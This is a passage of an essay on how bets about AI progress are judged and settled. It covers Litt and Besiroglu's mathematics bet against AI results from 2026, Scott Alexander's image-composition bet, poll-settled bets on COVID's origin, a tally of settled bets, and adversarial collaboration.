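In July 2025, after the Olympiad gold medals, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an Epoch AI interview published in January 2026, he said the open problems that AI had solved were at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem. He also said the models were "just not that good" at number theory, the field of the bet.

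A month later Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He had concluded that he was badly calibrated even about existing models. In April, traders on Besiroglu's market put the chance of success at 63%. Litt does not appear to have conceded since, although the results of the following months gave him much stronger reasons to.

### Applying the terms to the results of 2026

#### The unit-distance conjecture

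In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for one fixed ε above zero.

Erdős had used a square grid, which mathematicians can describe with a simple number system. The AI replaced that system with a series of ever larger ones that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point on the plane moves the point exactly one unit, so each of these numbers creates many pairs of points one unit apart. In a version that mathematicians later simplified, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

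The verification is strong. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, including Litt, give a version of the proof that they checked themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two theorems without proof, both from the earlier literature. A separate Lean version by another system assumes the same two.

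OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that a general model produced the solution without human input. This is the developer's own account, but Litt seems to accept it. He called the disproof the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). His co-author Jacob Tsimerman said he would accept the disproof for any journal, according to Summarised Essays' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026).

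The model generated the mathematical argument "in one shot", as Alon and colleagues explain in a footnote, but the paper was less autonomous because people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI product. The disproof was also a single result, and it answers a question in geometry, although the proof uses number theory, so it could not settle the bet alone.

#### The August results

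In August an unreleased version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory. The hypothesis holds that all the important zeros of a certain function (inputs where it equals zero) lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, and Claude also produced a formal proof that a computer can check.

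An employee with no special mathematical training had told Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude then ran for a day and a half, tried 650 ideas and produced 31 million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), according to RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*. The output alone would have exceeded the bet's budget only if it cost more than $3,200 per million tokens, far more than AI companies normally charge. This result satisfies Besiroglu's conditions on field, guidance and cost unusually well. Litt would still have to decide whether it reaches the level of the *Annals*.

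OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model the same month. Alberto (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model. That is an average of $200 per solution, one five-hundredth of the $100,000 budget. The estimate may leave out failed attempts, but if each attempt cost $200 and only one in 500 succeeded, the average cost per solution would still be within the budget.

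#### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. According to thezvi (2026), they belong to 372 families of related results and came from a single model that had tried about 4,000 problems. It used an average of three hours of computing per solution. In most cases people gave it one prompt, telling it to solve the problem even if it was "open".

This release is the best evidence that AI can repeat its successes. By one ranking, the model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. If those 90 were the only results good enough for the *Annals*, about one attempt in 44 succeeded. At that rate, the average cost per paper would stay within $100,000 if each attempt cost no more than $2,250. The release does not show directly that OpenAI stayed below that limit, because the cost of three hours of computing depends on how many chips the model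 used.

Only some of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and the three that OpenAI has withdrawn all lacked them. This counts in favour of the formally checked results, but a judge should not yet assume that all the remaining manuscripts are correct.

One of the most admired results is also the least clearly autonomous. The model proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, ruling out zeros throughout a strip of fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the most prestigious prize in mathematics. But it was one of the few results that took more than one prompt. The extra prompts would count as "detailed guidance" if they suggested a method, but not if they only asked the model to keep trying.

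People also chose the 4,000 problems. Besiroglu's wording seems to allow this, because naming a problem doesn't reveal how to solve it. But solving problems that others choose is only part of a mathematician's work. According to Alberto, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in August that Astra wasn't "posing interesting new conjectures".

Judging whether the manuscripts count as papers is harder. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that 25 leading mathematicians complained in an open letter in September that AI companies announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. The mathematicians called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, described a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude as "so poorly written". A journal could reject such a paper even if its theorem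 were important.

The bet compares papers by their level, though, and Besiroglu's clarification says that original research matters more than whether the output looks like a paper, so by that standard clumsy prose should not win Litt the bet. The October release probably meets the standard Besiroglu described, if enough of the number theory results are correct and were produced without mathematical guidance. Litt could more easily dispute that under his own phrase, "the best few papers".

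#### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with Claude in November, has passed stricter formal checks than the other results. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
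- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk. Yet on 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as "Unsolved". A bet that relied on the institute would therefore have stayed open when almost no doubt remained about the proof.

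Litt had said that an AI proof of this hypothesis would be enough by itself, but only if the AI worked autonomously. Alpöge steered the work, so it does not meet that condition. He wrote in a letter that thezvi quotes, "I guided us to the right situation", and Besiroglu's wording excludes this kind of mathematical guidance.

Alpöge published the proof as a four-page note and Lean code rather than as a conventional paper, and he admits that he announced the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted an explanation for colleagues. Alpöge says the work produced more than 250,000 pages, which suggests a large computing bill but doesn't show whether it exceeded $100,000.

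Litt did lose another bet because of the same proof. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet him, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. thezvi reports that Schwartz won $200. Any proof by the deadline counted, so nobody had to decide how much of the work Claude had done.

### When the judge has money at stake

Litt is judging a bet in which he has a stake, but his self-interest can distort the verdict in only one direction. If he rules that AI has succeeded, he pays, and nobody will suspect him of favouring himself. If he rules that it has failed, Besiroglu has reason to want a second opinion. The published terms don't provide for an appeal, although Caplan's bet on his economics exams does.

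Litt has reduced the risk by promising to lean towards Besiroglu and by saying publicly that he expects to lose. Retreating to a stricter standard now would embarrass him. He could have guarded against shifting the standard by naming several *Annals* papers from 2025 as examples of the required level. He could still do so, but he has now seen the AI results he would compare with those papers.

A party who judges their own bet can also be too generous. Someone who cares about their reputation may concede early to look fair, especially if the stake is small. The winner is unlikely to complain, but outsiders who treat the concession as evidence about AI could be misled. Litt should therefore publish his reasons for either verdict and name the papers he relied on.

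### Settling a bet by poll

For some questions, no judge can establish the answer before the deadline. Scott Alexander faced this problem in his bet on the origin of COVID. In 2024 he had argued that the virus came from nature, and one or more people who thought it had leaked from a laboratory bet against him. He at first kept the terms of the bet secret.

In August 2026 Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten the terms of a bet about the origin of Covid. The bet was on whether two years of new evidence would shift polls of superforecasters from leaning towards a natural origin to favouring a lab leak. The latest poll favoured a natural origin by about as much as before, so Alexander won $250,000. Peter Miller, who bet on the same side, won a similar amount. The losers chose to remain anonymous.

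The poll only had to establish what a group of good forecasters believed, which anyone can measure, so nobody had to rule on where the virus came from. The bettors also didn't have to find a neutral expert on a subject where most experts had already taken sides.

But a poll rewards people for predicting opinions, and opinions can stay the same for reasons unrelated to the truth. Alexander admitted that he was betting only partly on the merits of the argument. He was relying at least as much on the expectation that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

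Suppose that only decisive evidence would move the poll. The chance that the poll shifts towards a leak is then roughly

chance that decisive evidence appears × chance that it points to a leak

Someone who was 90% sure of a leak but saw only a 10% chance of decisive evidence within two years would put the chance of both at 9%, and so should have taken Alexander's side at even odds. His victory is therefore weak evidence about COVID's origin, though it shows that two more years of research and argument failed to persuade the forecasters.

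Polls have practical weaknesses too. The organisers have to ask similar people the same question each time, or a change in the participants could look like a change of opinion. Forecasters who know about the bet may favour one side. Keeping the bet secret from them helps, but a bettor with a large audience could still profit by persuading the forecasters.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how badly a poll could have settled a bet on AI. According to thezvi, Metaculus forecasters in July 2026 expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they still didn't expect one until 2035. Many of them don't update their forecasts often, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the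 year. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, so if a poll the day before had decided whether a proof was near, the sceptic would have won the bet.

A poll makes more sense when the people polled can examine what is in dispute. If Litt wanted to give up the role of judge, he and Besiroglu could ask a group of number theorists to rate recent AI papers alongside *Annals* papers from 2025, without telling them which were which. The group would have to skip any results its members recognised, including the most famous ones.

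## Declaring a result and reading what it shows

Bettors who have named a judge can still announce a result the judge hasn't seen. Scott Alexander did this in September 2022, three months into a three-year bet with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, about whether AI image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions. He had to withdraw the claim and didn't win until 2025.

### Alexander's bet with Vitor

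Alexander and Vitor disagreed about compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick. But when Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such mistakes, perhaps within months. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

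In *My Bet*, Alexander based his confidence on what he saw as a recurring hype cycle. A company releases an AI that does amazing things. A critic, usually Gary Marcus, finds simple tasks that it fails and argues that these tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger system of the same kind does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander tested this by giving a newer version of GPT-3 nine questions that GPT-2 had failed. By his count, it got five to seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also gave it credit for four and a half of six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed.

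He marked generously, and excused some wrong answers because Marcus had phrased the questions badly. He also admitted that the pattern didn't prove Marcus wrong, since programmers could have fixed every flaw that anyone pointed out in the 1960s chatbot ELIZA without giving it anything like human intelligence.

Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprints the terms:

- On 1 June 2025 the bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator that either of them could get access to. Alexander would choose which one.
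- The generator would make ten images for each prompt.
- Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had every detail right.
- The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog.
- If the two disagreed, Gwern Branwen would judge.

The ten tries made the test easier than it looks. If a generator draws a scene correctly with probability a, and each image is independent of the others, its chance of getting at least one right is

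1 − (1 − a)^10

This reaches 50% when a is about 6.7%, so a generator that drew each of the five scenes correctly one time in fifteen would have had an even chance of winning the bet for Alexander. The bet tested whether AI could draw such scenes at all and required very little reliability.

| Scene and style | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander) |
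|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth; stained glass | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; oil painting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail; digital art | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick; 3D render | No | No | No | No | Yes |
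| Farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball; pixel art | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

#### The claim of September 2022

With help from researchers and beta testers, Alexander tried the prompts on several new generators. Google's PARTI drew two scenes correctly but needed eleven images to get a third, one more than the bet allowed. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he replaced every person with a robot. He counted Imagen's cat, llama and basketball pictures as correct and declared that he had won. Alexander concedes in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that the basketball picture showed only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", wearing a little hat. He gave it the benefit of the doubt because asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw.

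His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI output, had ten raters judge whether each image matched its prompt. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. Five accepted the best llama, while others doubted that the globe near its tail was a bell or that the globe was attached to the tail. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that the bet should stay open, although it described itself as optimistic about AI and expected future models to succeed.

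The terms had no rule for a five-to-five split on the llama scene, but counting it as a success would have given Alexander only two scenes, too few to support his claim. Surge AI also showed raters the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick. This test helps check whether raters see a detail only because they are looking for it, though people describing a picture may also leave out details that are there.

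Even with better pictures, Alexander's claim would have been premature, because the terms set the test for 1 June 2025 and made no provision for an early win. He could also have consulted the judge, Branwen, and his opponent before announcing the result publicly. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

#### From failure to success

In January 2024 Chen's team tried again, to settle a forecasting question about whether any generator would have won the bet by the end of 2023. DALL-E 3 drew the cat and the farmer correctly. The llama still had no bell on its tail and the raven had no key. One fox finally wore lipstick, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding it. Chen decided that no generator had won, which surprised forecasters. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of success at 62%, according to Alexander, and Metaculus' *AI image model bet in 2023* (2022), which resolved to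 "No", shows a community forecast of 90%. The Metaculus question required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the pictures would be.

By December 2024 the bet was probably winnable. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's newer generator four out of five. Alexander later gave it three, because he thought the fox still lacked lipstick. Either score would have met the threshold, but he couldn't reach Chen for confirmation and let the bet run to its deadline.

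On 1 June 2025 a reader generated the images with ChatGPT 4o. By Alexander's count, the model got all five scenes right on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. Vitor had learned of Alexander's 2022 claim of victory from hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had changed the terms slightly, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He agreed that this was bad behaviour towards a real opponent and apologised.

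### Rules for claims, objections and void bets

Either bettor should be free to claim a win, but should first send the claim and the evidence to the opponent. Until the opponent accepts it or the judge rules, any public announcement should describe it as a claim. Outsiders can point to evidence, but the bettors need not answer every suggestion. After Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet on seven events, someone asked whether a planned British government computer would satisfy one of the conditions. One bettor replied that it would not, because the condition depended on the cost of training a model, not the cost of the hardware. That bettor was already thinking of paying early to avoid years of such premature claims.

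A concession needs less proof than a claim of victory, because the person conceding gives up money or credit. Each bettor should concede only for themselves, as Barnett did in March 2023 when he conceded without asking Besiroglu to join him. If the event hasn't happened yet, the concession should say so, so that readers don't mistake a forecast for a result.

#### Keeping the evidence

For a test like Alexander's, the claimant needs to keep the exact prompts, the name and version of the system, the date and every output in order. In 2022 Alexander edited Imagen's results so that the best of the ten pictures would always appear. Surge AI then couldn't rule out that a sharper copy would have shown lipstick on the fox. Another person told Alexander that a Google generator had passed the test in September 2024. Because that person had not published the images and couldn't remember all the details,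 the claim was useless even if it was right.

The bettors also need the original terms. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024), the loser, Chris, remembered owing a bottle of wine and told the winner he had won. The winner sent an address for payment, then noticed a clause at the end of the old agreement that meant Chris owed him nothing.

#### Scoring borderline outputs

A rule that accepts the best of ten attempts also magnifies mistakes by the person scoring them. Suppose all ten images for a prompt are wrong, and a rater mistakenly accepts one wrong image in ten. The chance that at least one gets through is

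1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If three raters vote independently and the majority decides, the error rate for each image falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that a wrong image gets through falls to about 25%. A claimant who scores alone and wants to win is likely to have an error rate above 10%.

Raters will agree more often if they mark details separately. The raven prompt has at least five: the stained glass, the woman, the library, the raven's position and the key. An image would pass only if a majority found every one of them. The bettors can score a few practice images beforehand to find unclear wording. Practice would probably have revealed the ambiguity that Surge AI's raters noticed in the factory prompt, which doesn't make clear whether the man or the cat wears the hat.

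The standard also has to stay the same. In 2022 the raters complained that most of the basketballs looked orange, but in 2025 Branwen allowed for the tint. The allowance didn't change the winner, because ChatGPT 4o would still have had four scenes without counting the one with the farmer. In a closer bet, Vitor could fairly have asked for the original raters.

#### Time for objections

A fixed period, such as thirty days, gives the opponent time to examine the evidence and name any condition it fails to meet. If the opponent doesn't reply, the judge should still check the claim, since the opponent may just have missed an email. Once the judge has ruled, only proof that the evidence was false should reopen the bet.

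Objections should refer to the written criteria. Caplan had an argument of this kind with Franck, his opponent in a bet about deaths from terrorism and riots. A reader commenting on *Franckly Absurd* (Caplan, 2018) explains that Franck reached 511 deaths by including 149 from the deliberate crash of a Germanwings airliner and 49 killings by French police. Without those two groups, his count would have been 313. Caplan called Franck's count absurd. The reader thought that Caplan had probably won but that the bet was badly defined. That seems right, because one person may call a deliberate crash terrorism while another calls it mass murder without a cause. Using a list of deaths from a source chosen in advance would have left them much less to argue about.

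#### When a bet is void

A bet should be void, with the stakes returned, if nobody can carry out the test for reasons outside the bettors' control and the two sides can't agree on a substitute. Imagen's refusal to draw people nearly raised this problem, but Alexander could choose any generator, so one company's policy would not have been enough to void the bet. If every suitable generator had refused, the bet would have had to be void unless Vitor agreed to use robots instead. A failed attempt to draw a farmer is evidence for Vitor's side, but a refusal to draw one is not.

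A side that is losing must not be able to get out of a bet by having it voided. Where possible, the judge should decide whether the test can go ahead before they see any results. A bet isn't void just because the answer is hard to find, since the two sides can agree in the terms who wins if nobody finds it.

### Rees and Pinker's disputed fact

A bet outside AI shows what happens without such a default. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the effect of a terror attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the $400 bet. He argued, among other things, that nothing close to this had happened before, since the largest bioterror attack had made 751 people ill and killed none.

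The bet's terms specified in detail how to count casualties, including which health organisations' figures to use, and excluded indirect deaths. COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties, but then the argument was about where the virus had come from. Rees had won if it had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker had won if it had spread naturally from animals. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the time limit had expired and the bet remained unsettled.

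In a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker explained that neither man had expected the events to be "so causally ambiguous". They quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would mean a win for Rees, and that the early consensus for a natural origin was too weak to settle the matter. They waited until Metaculus published a question on the origin of the virus, with a criterion and a deadline, and agreed to use that. Pinker won by that criterion, but accepted that his win "does not resolve the scientific question".

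The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, had predicted this outcome in *Wuhan wager*. He expected Rees to pay, although he still thought Rees should win. Ridley and Pinker could agree about who would pay but disagree about the origin of the virus because the bet had come to depend on what people could establish by a certain date rather than on what happened.

Both men agreed to end the bet this way, which was sensible for a small bet. Settling the original question would have cost far more. Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a debate on the same subject with stakes of $100,000. The two sides chose two judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in microbiology and an applied mathematician, and each was paid $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Even with that much work, judges can only weigh the evidence available at the time.

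### What Alexander's win supports

Alexander won a bet on five prompts and drew the broader conclusion that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. He thinks AI moves from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that people call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He accepts that humans are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but considers this a large difference of degree.

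Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won but argues that success on some prompts doesn't show that AI has mastered compositionality in general. He accuses Alexander of a "motte and bailey", proving a modest claim and then acting as if he had proved a much bolder one. Marcus asked ChatGPT 4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

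Alexander had reported a similar failure. He asked the model for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. The model didn't get it quite right. He compared the model to a person who hears a long request once and can't keep all of it in mind, but admitted he couldn't prove the comparison.

The four failures in Marcus's example can't show that the scene is beyond the model. If the model drew the stage correctly 20% of the time, it would have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of failing four times in a row, but an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, the number used in the bet. But a model that needs several attempts hasn't mastered the task in the ordinary sense of the word, so Marcus has the stronger argument about mastery.

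He also suspected that the bet's prompts had entered the training data after three years of public discussion. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander answered that ChatGPT 4o does as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. In an example from Marcus that supports Alexander's answer, the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Contamination therefore seems unlikely to explain the win. Results on the harder prompts suggest that in 2025 the model could combine a few unusual details but made more mistakes as the number of details grew.

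The pictures Marcus and Alexander cite cannot show whether the model understands what it draws. Marcus points out that many different mechanisms can produce the same output. This limits what the model's failures can prove, as well as its successes. A person who knows what a five-legged dog is might also draw one badly. But the result is strong evidence against Vitor's claim that drawing such scenes was "AI-complete", because a model with plenty of other weaknesses managed it.

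Alexander's win gives weaker support to the hype-cycle argument. In 2022 he imagined that a DALL-E 3 much like DALL-E 2, only larger, would solve all of these problems in a year or two. The actual DALL-E 3 drew two of the five scenes. He won with a later model, and because the terms allowed any method, the win doesn't show that size made the difference.

Marcus proposed a new, broader bet that obvious failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This would avoid contamination, because nobody would know the prompts in advance. It would also favour him, because he could keep searching until he found a failure. A fairer version would have a neutral person write a fixed number of new prompts and require a certain success rate.

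### Reading the record of settled bets

The bets on AI ability and mathematics that have ended so far look like a clear verdict on the sceptics.

| Period | Claim | Winner | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1978 | A program will beat David Levy at chess within ten years | Levy, who doubted it | Match against Chess 4.7 |
| 1974–1975 | A computer can play rook and pawn against rook correctly within a year | Levy, who doubted it | The developers paid |
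| 1977–about 1978 | A similar claim about the same ending | Vladimir Arlazarov, who expected success | Levy learned that he had lost |
| Five years to 1984 | A program will beat Levy | Levy, who doubted it | Match against Cray Blitz |
| 2017–2018 | A bot will beat StarCraft professionals in 2018 | Nobody | One bettor lists it as "Unclear" |
| 2022–2023 | At least two of seven advances will happen by 2026, or by 2030 | Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger, who expected them | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early |
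| 2022–2025 | AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky, who gave it the higher probability | Christiano conceded |
| 2022–2025 | AI will draw three of five difficult scenes | Alexander, who expected success | Branwen agreed and Vitor conceded |
| 2024–2026 | Someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Matt Schwartz, who bet on a proof | thezvi reports that Schwartz won $200 from Litt after Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of November 2026 |

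Sceptics won three of the four chess bets, but none of the bets made since 2022. These results can't be read as a success rate for either side, because the bets aren't a random sample. People choose whether to bet, and they look for opponents whose forecasts seem foolish, so a confident sceptic attracts more offers than a cautious one. Levy took part in all four chess bets, which makes them better evidence about him than about sceptics of his time.

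Famous bets are also more likely to be recorded than obscure ones. Alexander and Levy wrote about theirs, and Barnett, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in front of a large audience that kept track. Two colleagues who bet a lunch on a benchmark probably left no record, and a loser who refuses to pay has good reason not to mention the bet.

Deadlines distort the tally most, because only the side that expects AI to succeed can win early. If 100 ten-year bets started together and AI succeeded in 50 of them, at an even pace over the decade, its supporters would have won 25 bets after five years and the sceptics none. The current tally is skewed in the same way, because the Kapor–Kurzweil, Caplan–Barnett, Marcus–Brundage and Litt–Besiroglu bets are all still open.

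The recent results aren't independent, either. Progress in large AI models contributed to all four wins since 2022, and the Olympiad medal was also one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events. Counting wins also ignores the odds. Yudkowsky "won" with a forecast of 16%, which means he thought a gold medal was unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a fairer sample, because everyone answered the same questions and the organisers counted every question as it came due. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI while overestimating it in climate technology. Forecasters didn't choose opponents in the tournament, so that choice can't explain their error about AI.

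### Whether losers change their minds

Vitor wrote that he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and pointed out that he would have won a two-year bet. He now thought the examples had been too easy. He still considered compositionality one of the main struggles for current AI, and gave examples from programming. Claude could write several pages of correct code, but when he once asked it to add a small feature to a script, it returned a broken version half as long.

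His response is roughly what the terms justified, though it may look like an excuse. He had lost on a few short prompts, so he could reasonably keep some of his doubts about longer tasks. His remark about a two-year deadline is also fair, since DALL-E 3 had drawn only two of the scenes by January 2024. But he can't easily keep his original claim that solving the problem would take something close to human-level AI.

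Others changed their views more. Barnett brought forward his predicted date for AI that transforms human life by more than twenty years, and Litt changed his forecast before losing anything. Caplan admitted that his method had failed while his bet was still open. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, paid Julian Simon and dismissed the result.

These cases can't establish how often losers change their minds. People who bet in public and concede gracefully are probably more willing than most to revise their views, and all of these accounts come from the losers themselves. The effect of losing is also hard to separate from the effect of the news, because anyone who followed AI after 2022 had reasons to expect faster progress, whether or not they had bet money.

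Before the result, Christiano published how far an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, which gives readers the best starting point for comparing his beliefs before and after. Both sides of a bet should publish such figures beforehand and again a few months after the result, so that readers can check whether they revised their beliefs as much as they said they would. This includes winners, because Alexander's case shows that they can read too much into a victory.

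## Running an adversarial collaboration instead of a bet

One of the first things the two sides write down in an adversarial collaboration is how a result would change their beliefs, which bettors seldom publish. The method takes far more work than a bet, so it makes sense mainly where a bet would work poorly. Some disputes have too many parts for one wager. In others, the opponents expect much the same events over the next few years, as Yudkowsky and Christiano largely did. And sometimes the evidence won't exist unless the opponents run an experiment to produce it.

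### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman ended their 2001 study with advice for others, based on a protocol by Kahneman that they revised after their own mishaps. The eight suggestions in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* come to this:

1. A scholar who is tempted to write a critique proposes joint research instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to be the arbiter, who coordinates the work, rules on disagreements and collects the data.
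2. The sides agree on the details of a first study. Each names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how it would interpret results that contradict its theory. The arbiter records these statements.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, which they plan together.
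5. All the participants write one article. The arbiter can draft the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If the sides still disagree, each adds its own discussion, at a length fixed in advance.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. The article should then report that this happened.
7. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
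8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that the participants may be unable to agree on major revisions.

The extra experiment in the fourth step gives each side one chance to test its excuse for an unwelcome result. The sixth step prevents either side from suppressing a result it dislikes.

### What Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman found

Their experiments used a character called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and was active in social causes as a student. In earlier research, most people had judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

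Hertwig thought the error might come from the wording. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers people who are only one of the two. He predicted that the error would disappear if the question asked how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. They agreed that replacing "and are" with "who are" would remove the error.

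Each participant estimated the number for only one of the descriptions, so nobody could compare them directly. In some experiments the participants also estimated unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers. The average estimates for Linda were:

| Description | Experiment 1, one filler | Experiment 2, no filler | Experiment 3, five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
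| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| With "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the error appeared with all three wordings, so both men were wrong about "who are". Hertwig suspected the filler and proposed a second experiment without it, in which the error vanished with "and are" and "who are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman guessed that people think more carefully about a description they see alone. He proposed the third experiment, with five fillers that participants first had to rank, and the error came back. Participants made no error about a second character, James, in the first experiment, but the results for him followed the same pattern as Linda's in the other two.

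Kahneman would have won a bet on "and are" if he and Hertwig had run only the first experiment, and Hertwig would have won if they had run only the second. By running all three, they found that the fillers mattered, which neither had expected.

Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about how to explain the results. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation "conclusively rejected", because "and" and "and are" gave the same results in two of the three experiments. He admitted that the second experiment had completely surprised him and that he had explained it only afterwards. Hertwig replied that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are", so an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. He also thought ambiguity still explained the second experiment well.

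Twenty years later, researchers outside the collaboration added evidence for Kahneman's side. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated part of *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* with 1,032 participants. They found the conjunction error in the Linda problem but not in the James problem, and found no support for the idea that ambiguity caused it.

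### The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk

The first large attempt to apply the method to AI followed from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought 22 people together to find out why, and they reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

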